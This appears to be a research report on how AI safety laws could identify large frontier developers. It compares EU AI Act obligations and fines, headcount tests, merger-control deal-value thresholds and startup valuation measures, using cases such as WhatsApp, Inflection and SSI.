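The AI Act separates models from the systems that companies build with them. Inkling is a model, and a tool that used Inkling to screen job applicants would be an AI system. Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, is the closest match to the heavier duties in the US state laws. It has no exemption for small companies.

The EU AI Act's article *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same duties for a company with 60 employees as for Google. Any company that offers such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

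Two of the three labs may already have these duties, because Inkling and Beam both seem to exceed the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. However, Inkling's estimated total is close enough to the threshold that a small error could put it below. Labs that give their models away are also covered, because the Act's definition of a provider, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes those who supply models "for payment or free of charge".

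Thinking Machines and Reflection could still argue that their models are too far behind the leaders to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The independent experts who led its drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested remedies including a higher compute threshold, thresholds based partly on capability, and a quick way for companies to contest the presumption. They did not propose exempting companies with few staff or low sales.

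SSI has no such duties today because it has put no model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. But a company that uses a model only internally can still fall under the rules. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can count as putting a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, except when the model has systemic risk.

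For SSI, where it uses a model would matter more than how many people it employs. A lab that trained a model above 10^25 operations and used it in a working system at a Paris office might have duties in the EU even with no customers. If it used the model only in California, the EU AI Act would probably not apply, because it governs the EU market.

### Lighter compliance for small companies

The Act's preamble says SMEs should have simpler ways to comply with the rules for models, at a cost that is not excessive. The code of practice extends this to small mid-caps and suggests that the smallest signatories "may be exempted from some reporting commitments". It does not mention an exemption from testing models or protecting them against theft.

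Some small companies found this too vague. ACT, a trade association for small app developers, complained that a draft of the code offered SMEs no concrete tools or templates and in effect held them to the standards of major developers. Most of ACT's members have far less than $2 billion in funding. For a lab with that much, the argument for relief is mainly that its staff have limited time, and reducing its paperwork would address that without excusing it from safety tests.

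A company that signs the code must write a safety framework that takes account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. These requirements apply regardless of revenue. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties for new models began in August 2025 and that the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later.

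SME status matters more for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets small mid-caps use the simplified technical documentation that was previously only for SMEs. It also lets all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises simplify parts of their quality management system, an option that the original Act reserved for micro enterprises. This relief has little practical effect yet, because the Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

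The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it added definitions of both size categories to the Act. These definitions cite only the parts of the Commission's texts that contain the ceilings, not the parts on partner and linked enterprises. A lab with a rich owner might therefore argue that it can ignore the owner's staff and sales. The argument looks weak, because the preamble refers to the Commission's definitions as a whole, and the ownership rules determine which figures to compare with the ceilings.

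### Fines for a company with no turnover

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with no sales, the ceiling is therefore €15 million, and it stays there until turnover passes €500 million. The Commission's online copy of the rule, *Article 101*, contains no special ceiling for SMEs.

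Here the EU treats a pre-revenue lab more severely than the US states do, because the states' civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. But €15 million is a modest sum for a well-funded lab. It is 0.5% of €3 billion, and Reflection spends about as much on its SpaceX computing contract every three or four days. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million for the same breach.

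For AI systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* caps an SME's fine at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, rather than the higher. The Omnibus extended this protection to small mid-caps, except for practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Read literally, the rule gives an SME with no turnover a maximum fine of zero.

| Breach | Usual ceiling (whichever is higher) | SME with no turnover | Small mid-cap with no turnover |
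|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million | €15 million |
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | Zero | €35 million |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | Zero | Zero |
| Misleading information to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Zero | Zero |

A court might reject a fine of zero, because the Act also requires penalties to be effective and dissuasive. Authorities could also use measures other than fines, such as warnings or an order to withdraw a system from the market. The problem disappears once a lab has substantial sales. A company usually needs a product before it can break the rules for systems, but a lab can offer one to the public while it has almost no turnover. Reflection, for example, let people use Beam free of charge.

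The daily penalties that regulators usually rely on to make a reluctant company cooperate have a similar weakness. For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can charge up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A lab with no sales could argue that its maximum penalty is also zero, though regulators might reply that interest on its cash is income.

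### Headcount tests in the United States

California, New York and Illinois do not use headcount in their laws on catastrophic AI risk. Headcount tests are more common in American labor law. The Family and Medical Leave Act covers private employers with at least 50 employees, and the federal law on advance notice of mass layoffs generally covers those with at least 100. Headcount is close to what legislators care about in these laws, since it shows how many people an employer's decisions can affect.

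The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) sets a size limit for each industry to decide which companies can compete for government contracts reserved for small businesses. The limit is based on average annual revenue in some industries and average number of employees in others. For most research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, probably the best fit for an AI research lab, the limit is 1,000 employees. SSI and Reflection are far below that. Money from investors does not count toward either kind of limit.

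The SBA's rules take more account of investors than the state AI laws seem to. The SBA adds an affiliate's employees to a company's own, and it can treat a minority shareholder as an affiliate if that shareholder can block ordinary business decisions. A lab that gave a chip maker such a veto could therefore be too big for a contract reserved for small businesses, even if the chip maker owned only a few percent of the lab.

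Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, included an exemption based on headcount. As passed, it excused some companies that used AI systems and had fewer than 50 full-time employees from writing a risk management policy and carrying out impact assessments. They generally lost the exemption if they trained a system on their own data. Developers got no such exemption, so a lab with 33 employees would have had the same duties as one with 3,000.

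### Why frontier labs need so few people

A lab can train a much larger model with the same team by renting more chips, whereas a carmaker or hospital company usually has to hire more people to produce more. SSI expects the Nvidia deal to increase its computing power tenfold, but it will not need ten times as many researchers to use the extra capacity. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the largest language model the company knew of at the time, had 31 authors, although many other people built and ran the computers used to train the model.

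Many of the people who make a training run possible work for the lab's suppliers. They build the data center, repair the chips and keep the power on. The EU's definition counts people who work under the lab's direction, so a supplier's technicians would normally count toward the supplier's headcount, not the lab's.

A test that counts employees ignores most of what Reflection spends on building models. Even if each of its 230 employees cost $1 million a year, an invented and probably generous figure, its payroll would be $230 million. Its contract with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year, almost eight times as much.

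Large AI companies employ thousands of people, but many of those employees sell products, help customers or handle legal work. Headcount therefore tends to grow along with sales, and a staff test would often miss the same labs as a revenue test. The two tests can still give different results. Reflection passed 200 employees before it released a model, so a 200-employee threshold would have caught it while its sales were still negligible, though the same threshold would miss SSI.

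Lawmakers could set the headcount threshold low enough to cover SSI, for instance at 25 employees. But almost any company able to train a model with 10^26 operations would exceed that number, so the compute threshold alone would determine which developers had the heavier duties.

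## How does competition law catch valuable firms that earn little?

Germany, Austria, India and the United States all have rules that can bring a takeover before the competition authorities because of its price, even if the company being bought earns almost nothing. The EU also uses market value to identify the largest online platforms. These tests avoid some of the problems with revenue, but most apply only when someone buys a company or a stake in it, and a lab can train a dangerous model without being for sale.

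### WhatsApp and the limits of turnover

Merger control lets a competition authority examine a takeover, usually before it closes, and block it if it would harm competition. No authority has time to examine every takeover, so most countries make companies report only the larger ones, and they have traditionally measured size by turnover. This works well enough for supermarkets, because a chain with few sales has little power over its market, but badly when a large company buys a young one for what it might become. Such purchases are common in software and medicine, where a company can spend years attracting users or testing a drug before it earns much. Competition authorities therefore faced this problem well before anyone wrote laws on frontier AI.

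WhatsApp is the standard example of a valuable firm that earned little. In February 2014, Facebook (2014) announced that it would buy the messaging service for about $16 billion in cash and shares, plus $3 billion in restricted stock for its founders and employees. WhatsApp had more than 450 million monthly users. But it had only 55 employees and 2013 revenue of $10.2 million, according to The New York Times' *Facebook's $21.8 Billion Acquisition Lost $138 Million Last Year* (2014). A rise in Facebook's share price before the deal closed lifted the final price to $21.8 billion, about 2,000 times WhatsApp's annual revenue.

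Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. Even the lower of the two tests requires at least two of the merging companies to have more than €100 million each in EU turnover, and WhatsApp's worldwide turnover was less than a tenth of that. The European Commission reviewed the purchase only because Facebook asked it to. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) explains that Facebook would otherwise have had to report the deal separately in three EU countries. Those countries had tests based on market share, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Facebook US$122 Million For Providing Inaccurate Information*, which says the case started a debate about whether turnover is a suitable test for digital deals.

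The European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014 without conditions. It fined Facebook in 2017 for misleading it during the review, but left the approval in place. A size test only determines whether an authority looks at a company, and the authority may still find nothing to object to or miss something important.

### Thresholds based on price

Germany and Austria introduced deal-value thresholds in 2017, which require companies to report high-priced takeovers even if the target has low turnover. India added one in September 2024. The United States has used transaction size as a test for decades.

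| Country | Price above which companies may have to report | Required link to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €400 million | Target has substantial operations in Germany |
| Austria | €200 million | Target is active in Austria to a significant extent |
| India | 20 billion rupees, about $240 million when the rule began | Target has substantial operations in India; for a digital service, 10 percent of its users is enough |
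| United States | $133.9 million in 2026 | None for an American target; exemptions for some foreign ones |

The German rule still uses turnover to measure the buyer. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a legal guide, the companies must have more than €500 million in combined worldwide turnover, and one of them must have more than €50 million in Germany. The price replaces only the last part of the ordinary test, which requires a second company to have €17.5 million in German turnover, according to CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds*. This fits the rule's purpose, because the main worry is a "killer acquisition", in which an established company buys a promising rival before it can become a threat.

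The price includes everything of monetary value that the seller receives, plus any debts the buyer takes on, so a buyer cannot avoid the threshold by paying in shares instead of cash.

American law covers large purchases of voting shares as well as full takeovers, so an investment in a lab can require a confidential report to the government. Nvidia reportedly put $5 billion into SSI, about 37 times the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million. It would have had to report the investment if it bought voting shares and no exemption applied, such as the one for passive investors with no more than 10 percent. For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the companies must also meet a size test, but this counts assets as well as sales, so a lab with no customers and $1 billion in the bank would meet it.

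Countries require a local link because international law limits their power over foreign deals that do not affect them. Without this requirement, Germany could demand a report when one Californian company bought another that had no connection with Germany.

German officials generally judge a target's link to Germany by signs such as user numbers, data and research. They generally don't use turnover, because that would again miss the low-earning firms the rule was meant to catch. A company that does research in Germany aimed at a future product can qualify before it has any customers there.

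Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted the required link to Germany broadly in June 2025, in a case about Facebook's purchase of Kustomer, an American maker of customer service software. According to Perkins Coie's *German Court Clarifies Scope Of Substantial Domestic Operations*, the court decided it was enough that German businesses used Kustomer to handle data about their own customers. In its *Competition Outlook 2026*, Noerr expects the price threshold to catch more deals as a result.

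The Kustomer case also shows that a threshold in one small country can lead to an EU-wide review. Facebook's purchase of Kustomer did not meet the EU's own thresholds, but it seems to have qualified for review in Austria because of its price. Facebook reported the deal there on March 31, 2021, and Austria asked the European Commission to review it. In January 2022 the Commission approved the deal on the condition that Facebook give competing software companies free access to its messaging services for ten years.

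### How often the price decides

Few German merger cases depend on the price. In August 2026 the federal government sent legislators a bill to revise German competition law, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). According to the bill, companies have reported about 875 mergers a year since January 2021. Its figures imply that about 30 of these, or between 3 and 4 percent, qualify only because of the price.

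*Aqui-hire*, an article by the law firm Noerr, gives a lower figure of around 130 cases since the threshold began, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals. That comes to fewer than 20 a year. The number may have grown over time, or the two sources may count cases differently.

Most of these deals are probably harmless. The bill would let companies send a short notice first, and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, would then have two weeks to demand a full report. The government expects the price test alone to catch about 32 deals a year under the new rules and thinks the authority would need a full report on only two. If so, about 94 percent of the deals that the price test adds would be false positives.

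This matters little because each false positive costs little. The German government estimates that an ordinary merger report takes 60 hours of staff time and €15,000 in legal advice, or about €19,000 in all, before the authority's fee. That is about 0.005 percent of a €400 million deal. The short notice would cost about a third as much, while the rare case that goes to an in-depth investigation costs about €240,000.

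Competition law uses a deal-value threshold as an easy-to-apply first filter, the same role Heim and Koessler recommend for training compute. False positives would matter more in an AI law that imposed years of duties on every company above its threshold.

The government also says it knows of no startup that has failed to find a buyer because of the threshold. This is weak evidence, because a buyer put off by the prospect of a review may never make an offer. But Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, is confident enough in the threshold to want it lowered, and Noerr reports that he has proposed €300 million.

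### Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

Inflection, an AI lab founded in 2022, had released a chatbot called Pi but had little revenue. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees without buying the company. Microsoft also made agreements on financing and on the use of Inflection's intellectual property.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as part of a merger. *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) explains that the hiring and Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders together amounted to a de facto takeover. The authority put the total value above €400 million, so Inflection's low turnover was no obstacle to merger control. Mondaq points out that the price Microsoft was willing to pay revealed a competitive potential that Inflection's sales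 did not.

It is odd to calculate turnover for a group of employees, since the sales belong to the company they leave. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) presumes that the German authority used all of Inflection's turnover, because it had concluded that the staff and agreements made up the company's entire competitive potential. Even that total was below the ordinary German thresholds.

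Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany for the company to have substantial operations there. The Bundeskartellamt therefore had no power to review the deal and closed its proceedings in November 2024.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the merits of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. It opened its inquiry on July 16, 2024 and approved the deal on September 4, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Besides using a turnover test, British law covers mergers between companies that together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK, so a target with low sales can qualify.

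The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* concludes that the deal was a "relevant merger situation", the British term for a merger the authority can review, but had no realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition. According to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval*, the CMA considered that the team's collective know-how might be enough by itself to count as an enterprise.

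The German and British authorities both noticed that Inflection had few local users. According to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, this prevented a review in Germany but was a reason to approve the deal in Britain. The British approach lets the authority examine the whole case before it decides that a small local presence makes the deal harmless.

Germany may move closer to this with the August bill, which would extend the price test to targets that are likely to become substantially active in Germany, normally within two years. The German government cites Microsoft's deals with Inflection and OpenAI as examples of what current law misses. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made it widely known. An expert commission that advises the government had suggested dropping the requirement for a link to Germany, but the bill only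 weakens it.

The change would make the test harder to apply, because a company would have to predict its own expansion and guess whether officials would agree. BDI, the main German industry federation, complains of "new uncertainties" in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*. A&O Shearman points out in *German merger control amendments* that the short notice would have to cover the target's future activities too, and expects companies that need certainty to keep preparing full reports. Jeglinski (2026) reports in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* that experts gave parliament differing opinions of the bill in October.

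Even a very valuable lab can make a deal that merger rules don't cover. When Microsoft partnered with the French lab Mistral in 2024, the CMA found that Microsoft would own less than 1 percent of Mistral and could not influence its policy. According to Linklaters, the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction.

### The Illumina/Grail ruling and call-in powers

The EU itself has no deal-value threshold. The European Commission tried to fill the gap with Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets an EU country ask it to examine a merger below the EU's turnover thresholds. According to the Commission's summary in the Kustomer case, the merger must affect trade between EU countries and threaten to significantly affect competition in the country that asks.

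In 2021 the Commission began to accept countries' requests to review mergers that they had no power to review themselves. It used this policy against Illumina, an American maker of DNA sequencing machines that was buying Grail for about $8 billion. Grail was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in the EU, so no turnover test there could catch the deal. The Commission blocked the purchase in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it during the review.

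On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, because a country cannot refer a merger to the Commission if its own law does not allow it to examine that merger. The court considered it important that companies can tell in advance which authority to notify, and the Commission's policy had made this very hard. The Commission withdrew its decisions against Illumina.

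The ruling also ended the Commission's work on Inflection. Bird & Bird note that the Commission, like the CMA, had concluded that Microsoft's hiring was a merger. But Inflection fell below the EU's thresholds, and the countries that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. The Commission announced on September 18 that it would take no decision, which left the German authority to decide whether it could act alone.

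Some countries also get around the problem with a call-in power, which lets an authority demand a review of a particular merger even though it falls below the ordinary thresholds. Italy has had one since 2022 and Denmark since July 2024. These powers became more useful after the ruling, because a country that can call in a merger under its own law can then ask the Commission to take over the review.

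In October 2024, Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips among many jobs, to the European Commission. The Commission approved the purchase that December. Nvidia challenged the referral in court, arguing that it conflicted with the Illumina ruling.

A call-in power can apply to a company with no revenue and no obvious price, and companies cannot avoid it by staying just below a threshold. But they also cannot be sure whether they will face a review, which was the court's concern in the Illumina case. The authority must also find out about a case before it can call it in. Companies usually announce large takeovers, but a lab can begin a training run without telling anyone.

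### Market value as a test of standing size

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies a size test to companies even when there is no deal to review. Since 2023 it has placed extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run online services on which many other businesses depend. The Act presumes a company is large enough if it had at least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or if its average market value in the last year was at least €75 billion.

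The company must also run the same service in at least three EU countries, and the service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years. The European Commission checked these thresholds for each service when it designated Meta, Facebook's parent company.

The DMA's market value test also covers private companies, because it accepts an "equivalent fair market value" for a company without publicly traded shares. ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, challenged the test's use in its case, arguing that most of its value came from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in July 2024, reasoning that a high global value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected the company's financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. The decision is probably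 the closest precedent for using a private valuation to trigger duties for an AI lab.

But high value alone does not make a company a gatekeeper. If SSI's valuation rose to €75 billion, it would still fall outside the DMA because it has no users. The user thresholds suit a law about companies that stand between businesses and their customers, but they would not suit a law about dangerous models.

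The proposed American Innovation and Choice Online Act used a similar test with a much higher threshold. It would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, and it defined those platforms partly as having more than $550 billion in annual US sales or in average market value. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2022, but it never became law.

That definition depended almost entirely on market value. Amazon, which had the highest sales of the technology companies the bill targeted, had about $314 billion in US sales in 2021, so the sales test alone would have missed it. Appenzeller and Perault cite the $550 billion figure in their case for revenue thresholds, but without the market-value test the bill would have missed the companies its sponsors had in mind.

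### A duty without a deal

German merger law lets a target qualify by turnover or by price, so the price test can only bring in more deals. The revenue threshold in the state AI laws, by contrast, can only exclude developers, because they must also meet a compute threshold. The German experience suggests that an alternative to turnover need not catch many more companies. It also shows that an additional requirement can do harm, because Inflection met the price test but was excluded for lacking the required local link.

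A purchase price is also a fairly good measure for merger control. The buyer is risking its own money and has usually inspected the target, and officials can check the figure against the contract. The price reflects how much a competitor's future is worth to the company taking it over, which is what officials care about. It is a much weaker measure of catastrophic risk; WhatsApp, for example, sold for $21.8 billion and could not have helped anyone build a biological weapon.

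Nvidia has discussed buying Reflection. At Reflection's March valuation of $25 billion, the price would be more than 50 times the German threshold, and Nvidia's turnover is far above the minimum for a buyer. German officials would then have to decide whether Beam's users in Germany gave Reflection substantial operations there. In the United States, the companies would have to report the deal because of its size. If Nvidia hired Reflection's staff instead, Germany could still treat that as a merger, as it did with Inflection.

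But each authority would ask whether the takeover would harm competition, not how Reflection protects its model weights. Unless the authority attached conditions, it would have no further role after approving the deal. The state AI laws would count Nvidia's revenue, not the takeover price.

If nobody buys a lab, most of these rules never apply to it. The American rule on voting shares comes closest to an exception because it can require a report of an investment. But that report concerns the effect on competition, and the lab may go a year or more before it raises money again. The last publicly known price for SSI's shares dates from April 2025, but the company could begin a large training run at any time, with or without a new investor.

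## Would a test based on valuation work for AI labs?

A valuation threshold would cover a well-funded lab long before its first sale, which a revenue threshold cannot do. But valuation is a poor measure of danger, because it reflects how much investors expect a company to make. Some financial software companies have higher valuations than labs that train large models. A valuation threshold would make more sense alongside a compute threshold, though lawmakers would still have to say how to calculate a company's valuation.

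### From a share price to a valuation

A private company's valuation is the share price in its latest sale of shares multiplied by its total number of shares. That total includes shares the company sold years ago at much lower prices. It also includes employees' options to buy shares, even those the company has set aside but not yet granted.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses the payments company Square as its main example. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling about 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. It then had about 388 million shares and options in total, so its valuation was $15.46 × 388 million, or about $6 billion.

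The new shares made up only 2.5 percent of the total, and nobody had offered $15.46 for the rest. Multiplying the share price by the total number of shares works well for most companies on the stock market, because their shares are usually all alike and investors trade them every day. Square's shares were not all alike and did not trade daily, but the financial press still reported that the company was worth $6 billion.

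### Special rights for new investors

Square's new investors received shares with protections that ordinary shares lacked. If another company bought Square, these investors would get at least $15.46 a share before other shareholders got anything. If Square listed on the stock market, they would get at least $18.56 worth of stock for each share. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share and had to give them extra shares to make up the difference.

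To see how such rights inflate a valuation, suppose investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a lab, valuing it at $10 billion, and have the right to get their money back first. The lab is equally likely to end up worth $14 billion or $600 million. In the good case the investors' tenth is worth $1.4 billion, and in the bad case they take the whole $600 million. They receive $1 billion on average, so they paid a fair price. But the lab is worth only $7.3 billion on average. The other $2.7 billion of its valuation comes from pricing everyone else's shares as if they had the same protection.

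Gornall and Strebulaev measured this effect in American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found 156 that fit their criteria, and 135 of these had complete enough legal documents. Lawyers and law students read the documents to find out what each class of shares would receive if the company was sold, listed or closed. The researchers then modeled how much each company might eventually sell for, and solved for the company's present value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid.

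In the final version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev report that valuations averaged 48 percent above this fair value. At 14 companies the valuation was more than double the fair value, and 65 of the 135 had a fair value below $1 billion. The size of the error depended on the terms. They put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion, about a third of the reported figure, while Uber's valuation was only 12 percent too high because its latest investors had few extra rights.

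These fair values come from a model rather than actual sales, so they depend on the model's assumptions. In the 2017 version, the median valuation was 37 percent above fair value, and changing the assumptions gave figures from 23 to 48 percent. The model also assumes that investors paid a fair price for their own shares, so if they are too optimistic about a lab, its modeled fair value will also be too high.

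An error of this size would matter only for a lab near the threshold. If Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation were 48 percent too high, the company would be worth about $8 billion, below a $10 billion threshold. The same correction would leave Safe Superintelligence (SSI) worth more than $21 billion, still well above it.

Special rights can also make a struggling company look as if it is growing. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during the financial crisis, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back, ahead of all other shareholders, if someone bought the company. Its reported valuation rose 36 percent from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate from their model that its value fell 67 percent. They don't accuse SpaceX of misleading anyone, since a company may have to offer such terms to raise money in a bad year.

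### Two prices in one round

Some startups now sell shares at two very different prices within days or weeks. In March, Starcloud, which wants to build data centers in space, put its valuation at $1.1 billion when it announced a $170 million funding round. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first part of the round at a valuation of $250 million days earlier. Startups accept the lower price because a famous investor's name helps them attract other investors.

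It is unclear how common these deals are. An investor told Newcomer that they made up about 25 percent of the deals he had seen in recent months, and six other investors gave similar accounts. Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records, counted only 20 in six to twelve months, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, an article by a lawyer who works on startup deals. The investors see mostly young startups, and Carta's data may miss some deals.

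A valuation threshold would have to specify which price counts. In the law firm's example, a company sells shares at a valuation of $200 million and then at $500 million three to eight weeks later. Under a $300 million threshold, it would be small at the first price and large at the second. Sometimes the increase is genuine, for instance if the company released an impressive product in between, but an official would have trouble telling whether it was.

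A high valuation helps founders recruit staff and impress customers, but a legal threshold would give some of them a reason to want a low one. American tax rules already have this effect. Companies that grant stock options need a separate valuation of their ordinary shares, known as a 409A valuation, and a low figure reduces tax. Gornall and Strebulaev note that these valuations commonly use assumptions that lower the figure. They cite data from eShares, which produces such valuations, showing that the latest investors typically paid almost three times the 409A value of an ordinary share. In their own sample of larger companies, investors typically paid only about 1.4 times that value.

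A lab just below the threshold could also postpone its next share sale, or borrow from investors and agree to convert the loan into shares later. Waiting would be hard for a lab like Reflection, which has a large computing bill every month. No such method could plausibly make a lab worth $12 billion look like a small business.

### What a valuation captures

A lab's valuation can rise long before it has anything to sell, because investors pay for what they think it will become. SSI's valuation rose from about $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months while the company had no revenue. A $10 billion threshold would have covered SSI in April 2025, Thinking Machines that July and Reflection in March 2026, all before any of them had released a model.

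Investors may also know things that regulators don't. Nvidia saw some of SSI's secret research before investing, so the price it paid may reflect how well that research is going. A rule based on the price would let officials use this information without seeing the research.

A lab's valuation combines its chance of success with the size of the reward. An investor might pay the same for a lab with a 5 percent chance of reaching $1 trillion as for a software company that is certain to be worth $50 billion. A valuation test would treat the two the same, although the lab might build a very dangerous system and the software company almost certainly won't. Investors also have little reason to pay less for a lab with poor security unless they expect the poor security to cost them money.

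Venture capitalists set these prices, but 91 percent of those surveyed by Gornall, Strebulaev and two other researchers thought unicorns were overvalued.

### Old prices and market slumps

A lab's valuation can stay the same for a year or more while its models change completely. Private companies typically raise money every 12 to 24 months, according to Gornall and Strebulaev. A lab that raised money in January could train a far more capable model by December and still have its January valuation.

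Databases sometimes disagree about a company's latest valuation. When Gornall and Strebulaev looked up an investment that Uber received in January 2016, three databases gave valuations of $7 billion, $14 billion and $66.6 billion. A law could solve this problem by requiring labs to report the price and terms of every share sale to the state.

Lawmakers could also require a new appraisal every year, as companies already need for their stock options. But an appraiser valuing a lab with no sales has little evidence besides the last share price, so the new figure might not be much more informative than the old one.

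Valuations also change for reasons unrelated to the lab. Suppose a law sets its threshold at $20 billion, and a market slump halves the value of a lab that was worth $32 billion. At its next share sale, the lab would be valued at $16 billion and lose its heavier duties, even though its model would be just as able to help someone build a weapon. The lab might also have less money to spend on security. If it offered new investors generous terms, as SpaceX did in 2008, its reported valuation might not reflect the slump, and the lab would keep its duties only because that valuation was overstated.

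### Valuable companies that build on other companies' models

Ramp provides companies with payment cards and software for managing their spending. It was valued at $60 billion in November 2026, according to *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies by the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners and the news outlet Newcomer. The ranking classes Ramp as an AI application company, not a developer of foundation models, so Ramp presumably relies mostly on models that other companies have trained.

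If a law on catastrophic risk used valuation alone, Ramp would be a false positive. It is valued at more than SSI and Thinking Machines combined, at their last known prices, so any threshold low enough to include either lab would also include Ramp.

Ramp is not unusual. The first ten companies in the ranking all have valuations of at least $17.5 billion, but Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer label only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and the voice specialist ElevenLabs, as foundation model developers. The others include the payments company Stripe and the self-driving car company Waymo. Some of them train their own models, but a high valuation does not show whether a company does.

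The most valuable AI labs do seem to be among the most capable. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most valuable companies in the ranking at $965 billion and $852 billion, build some of the world's best models. But both earn far more than $500 million a year, so a revenue threshold already covers them.

A compute threshold would remove most of these false positives. If the states kept their threshold of 10^26 operations and used valuation only to decide which frontier developers are large, Ramp would have no duties under the law unless it trained a frontier model. The states could also classify a developer as large if either its revenue or its valuation was high enough. The valuation test could then only add companies to those covered by the revenue test, like the price test in German merger law, so an outdated or manipulated valuation would never exempt a developer with high revenue.

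A valuation threshold would have to be fairly high to exempt many startups that train frontier models. Investors usually buy a minority of a company, so a lab that sells a fifth of its shares for $200 million is valued at $1 billion. A training run of 10^26 operations costs at least about $70 million, so most startups that could afford one would probably already be worth more than $1 billion, and a threshold at that level would exempt few of them.

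Some developers have no valuation of their own. Google DeepMind is one, because Alphabet owns it. A rule that counted the value of parent companies would cover DeepMind, but not a nonprofit lab or one that a rich founder funds personally.

### The equity test in the Algorithmic Accountability Act

Congress has considered a valuation threshold for AI before, in a bill about a different kind of harm. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), which Senator Ron Wyden introduced, would make companies assess how their automated systems affect people in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. It would cover a company that uses such systems and has more than $50 million in average annual receipts *or* more than $250 million in equity value. For companies that supply the systems, the thresholds would be $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value.

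Wyden reintroduced the bill in 2025. The new version keeps the $250 million threshold, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2164*. The Senate sent it to a committee on June 25, 2025, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since.

The 2023 bill does not properly explain how to work out equity value. It requires companies to follow two paragraphs of the tax code, which appear in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 448*, but those paragraphs cover annual receipts, not the value of shares. They explain how to combine the receipts of related companies, how to treat a company less than three years old, and how to adjust for a short tax year.

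The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law, would have to fill the gap. The bill requires it to help companies find out whether the law covers them and lets it write any further rules it needs. It could choose from at least three measures:

- the valuation from the latest share sale;
- a lower appraisal, like the ones companies use for tax;
- equity as accountants record it, which is what a company owns minus what it owes.

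All three would probably be far above $250 million for a lab with $3 billion in cash and no debts, but they could easily give different results for a smaller startup. The accounting measure would also fall as a lab spent its cash on training, much as the EU's balance sheet total does.

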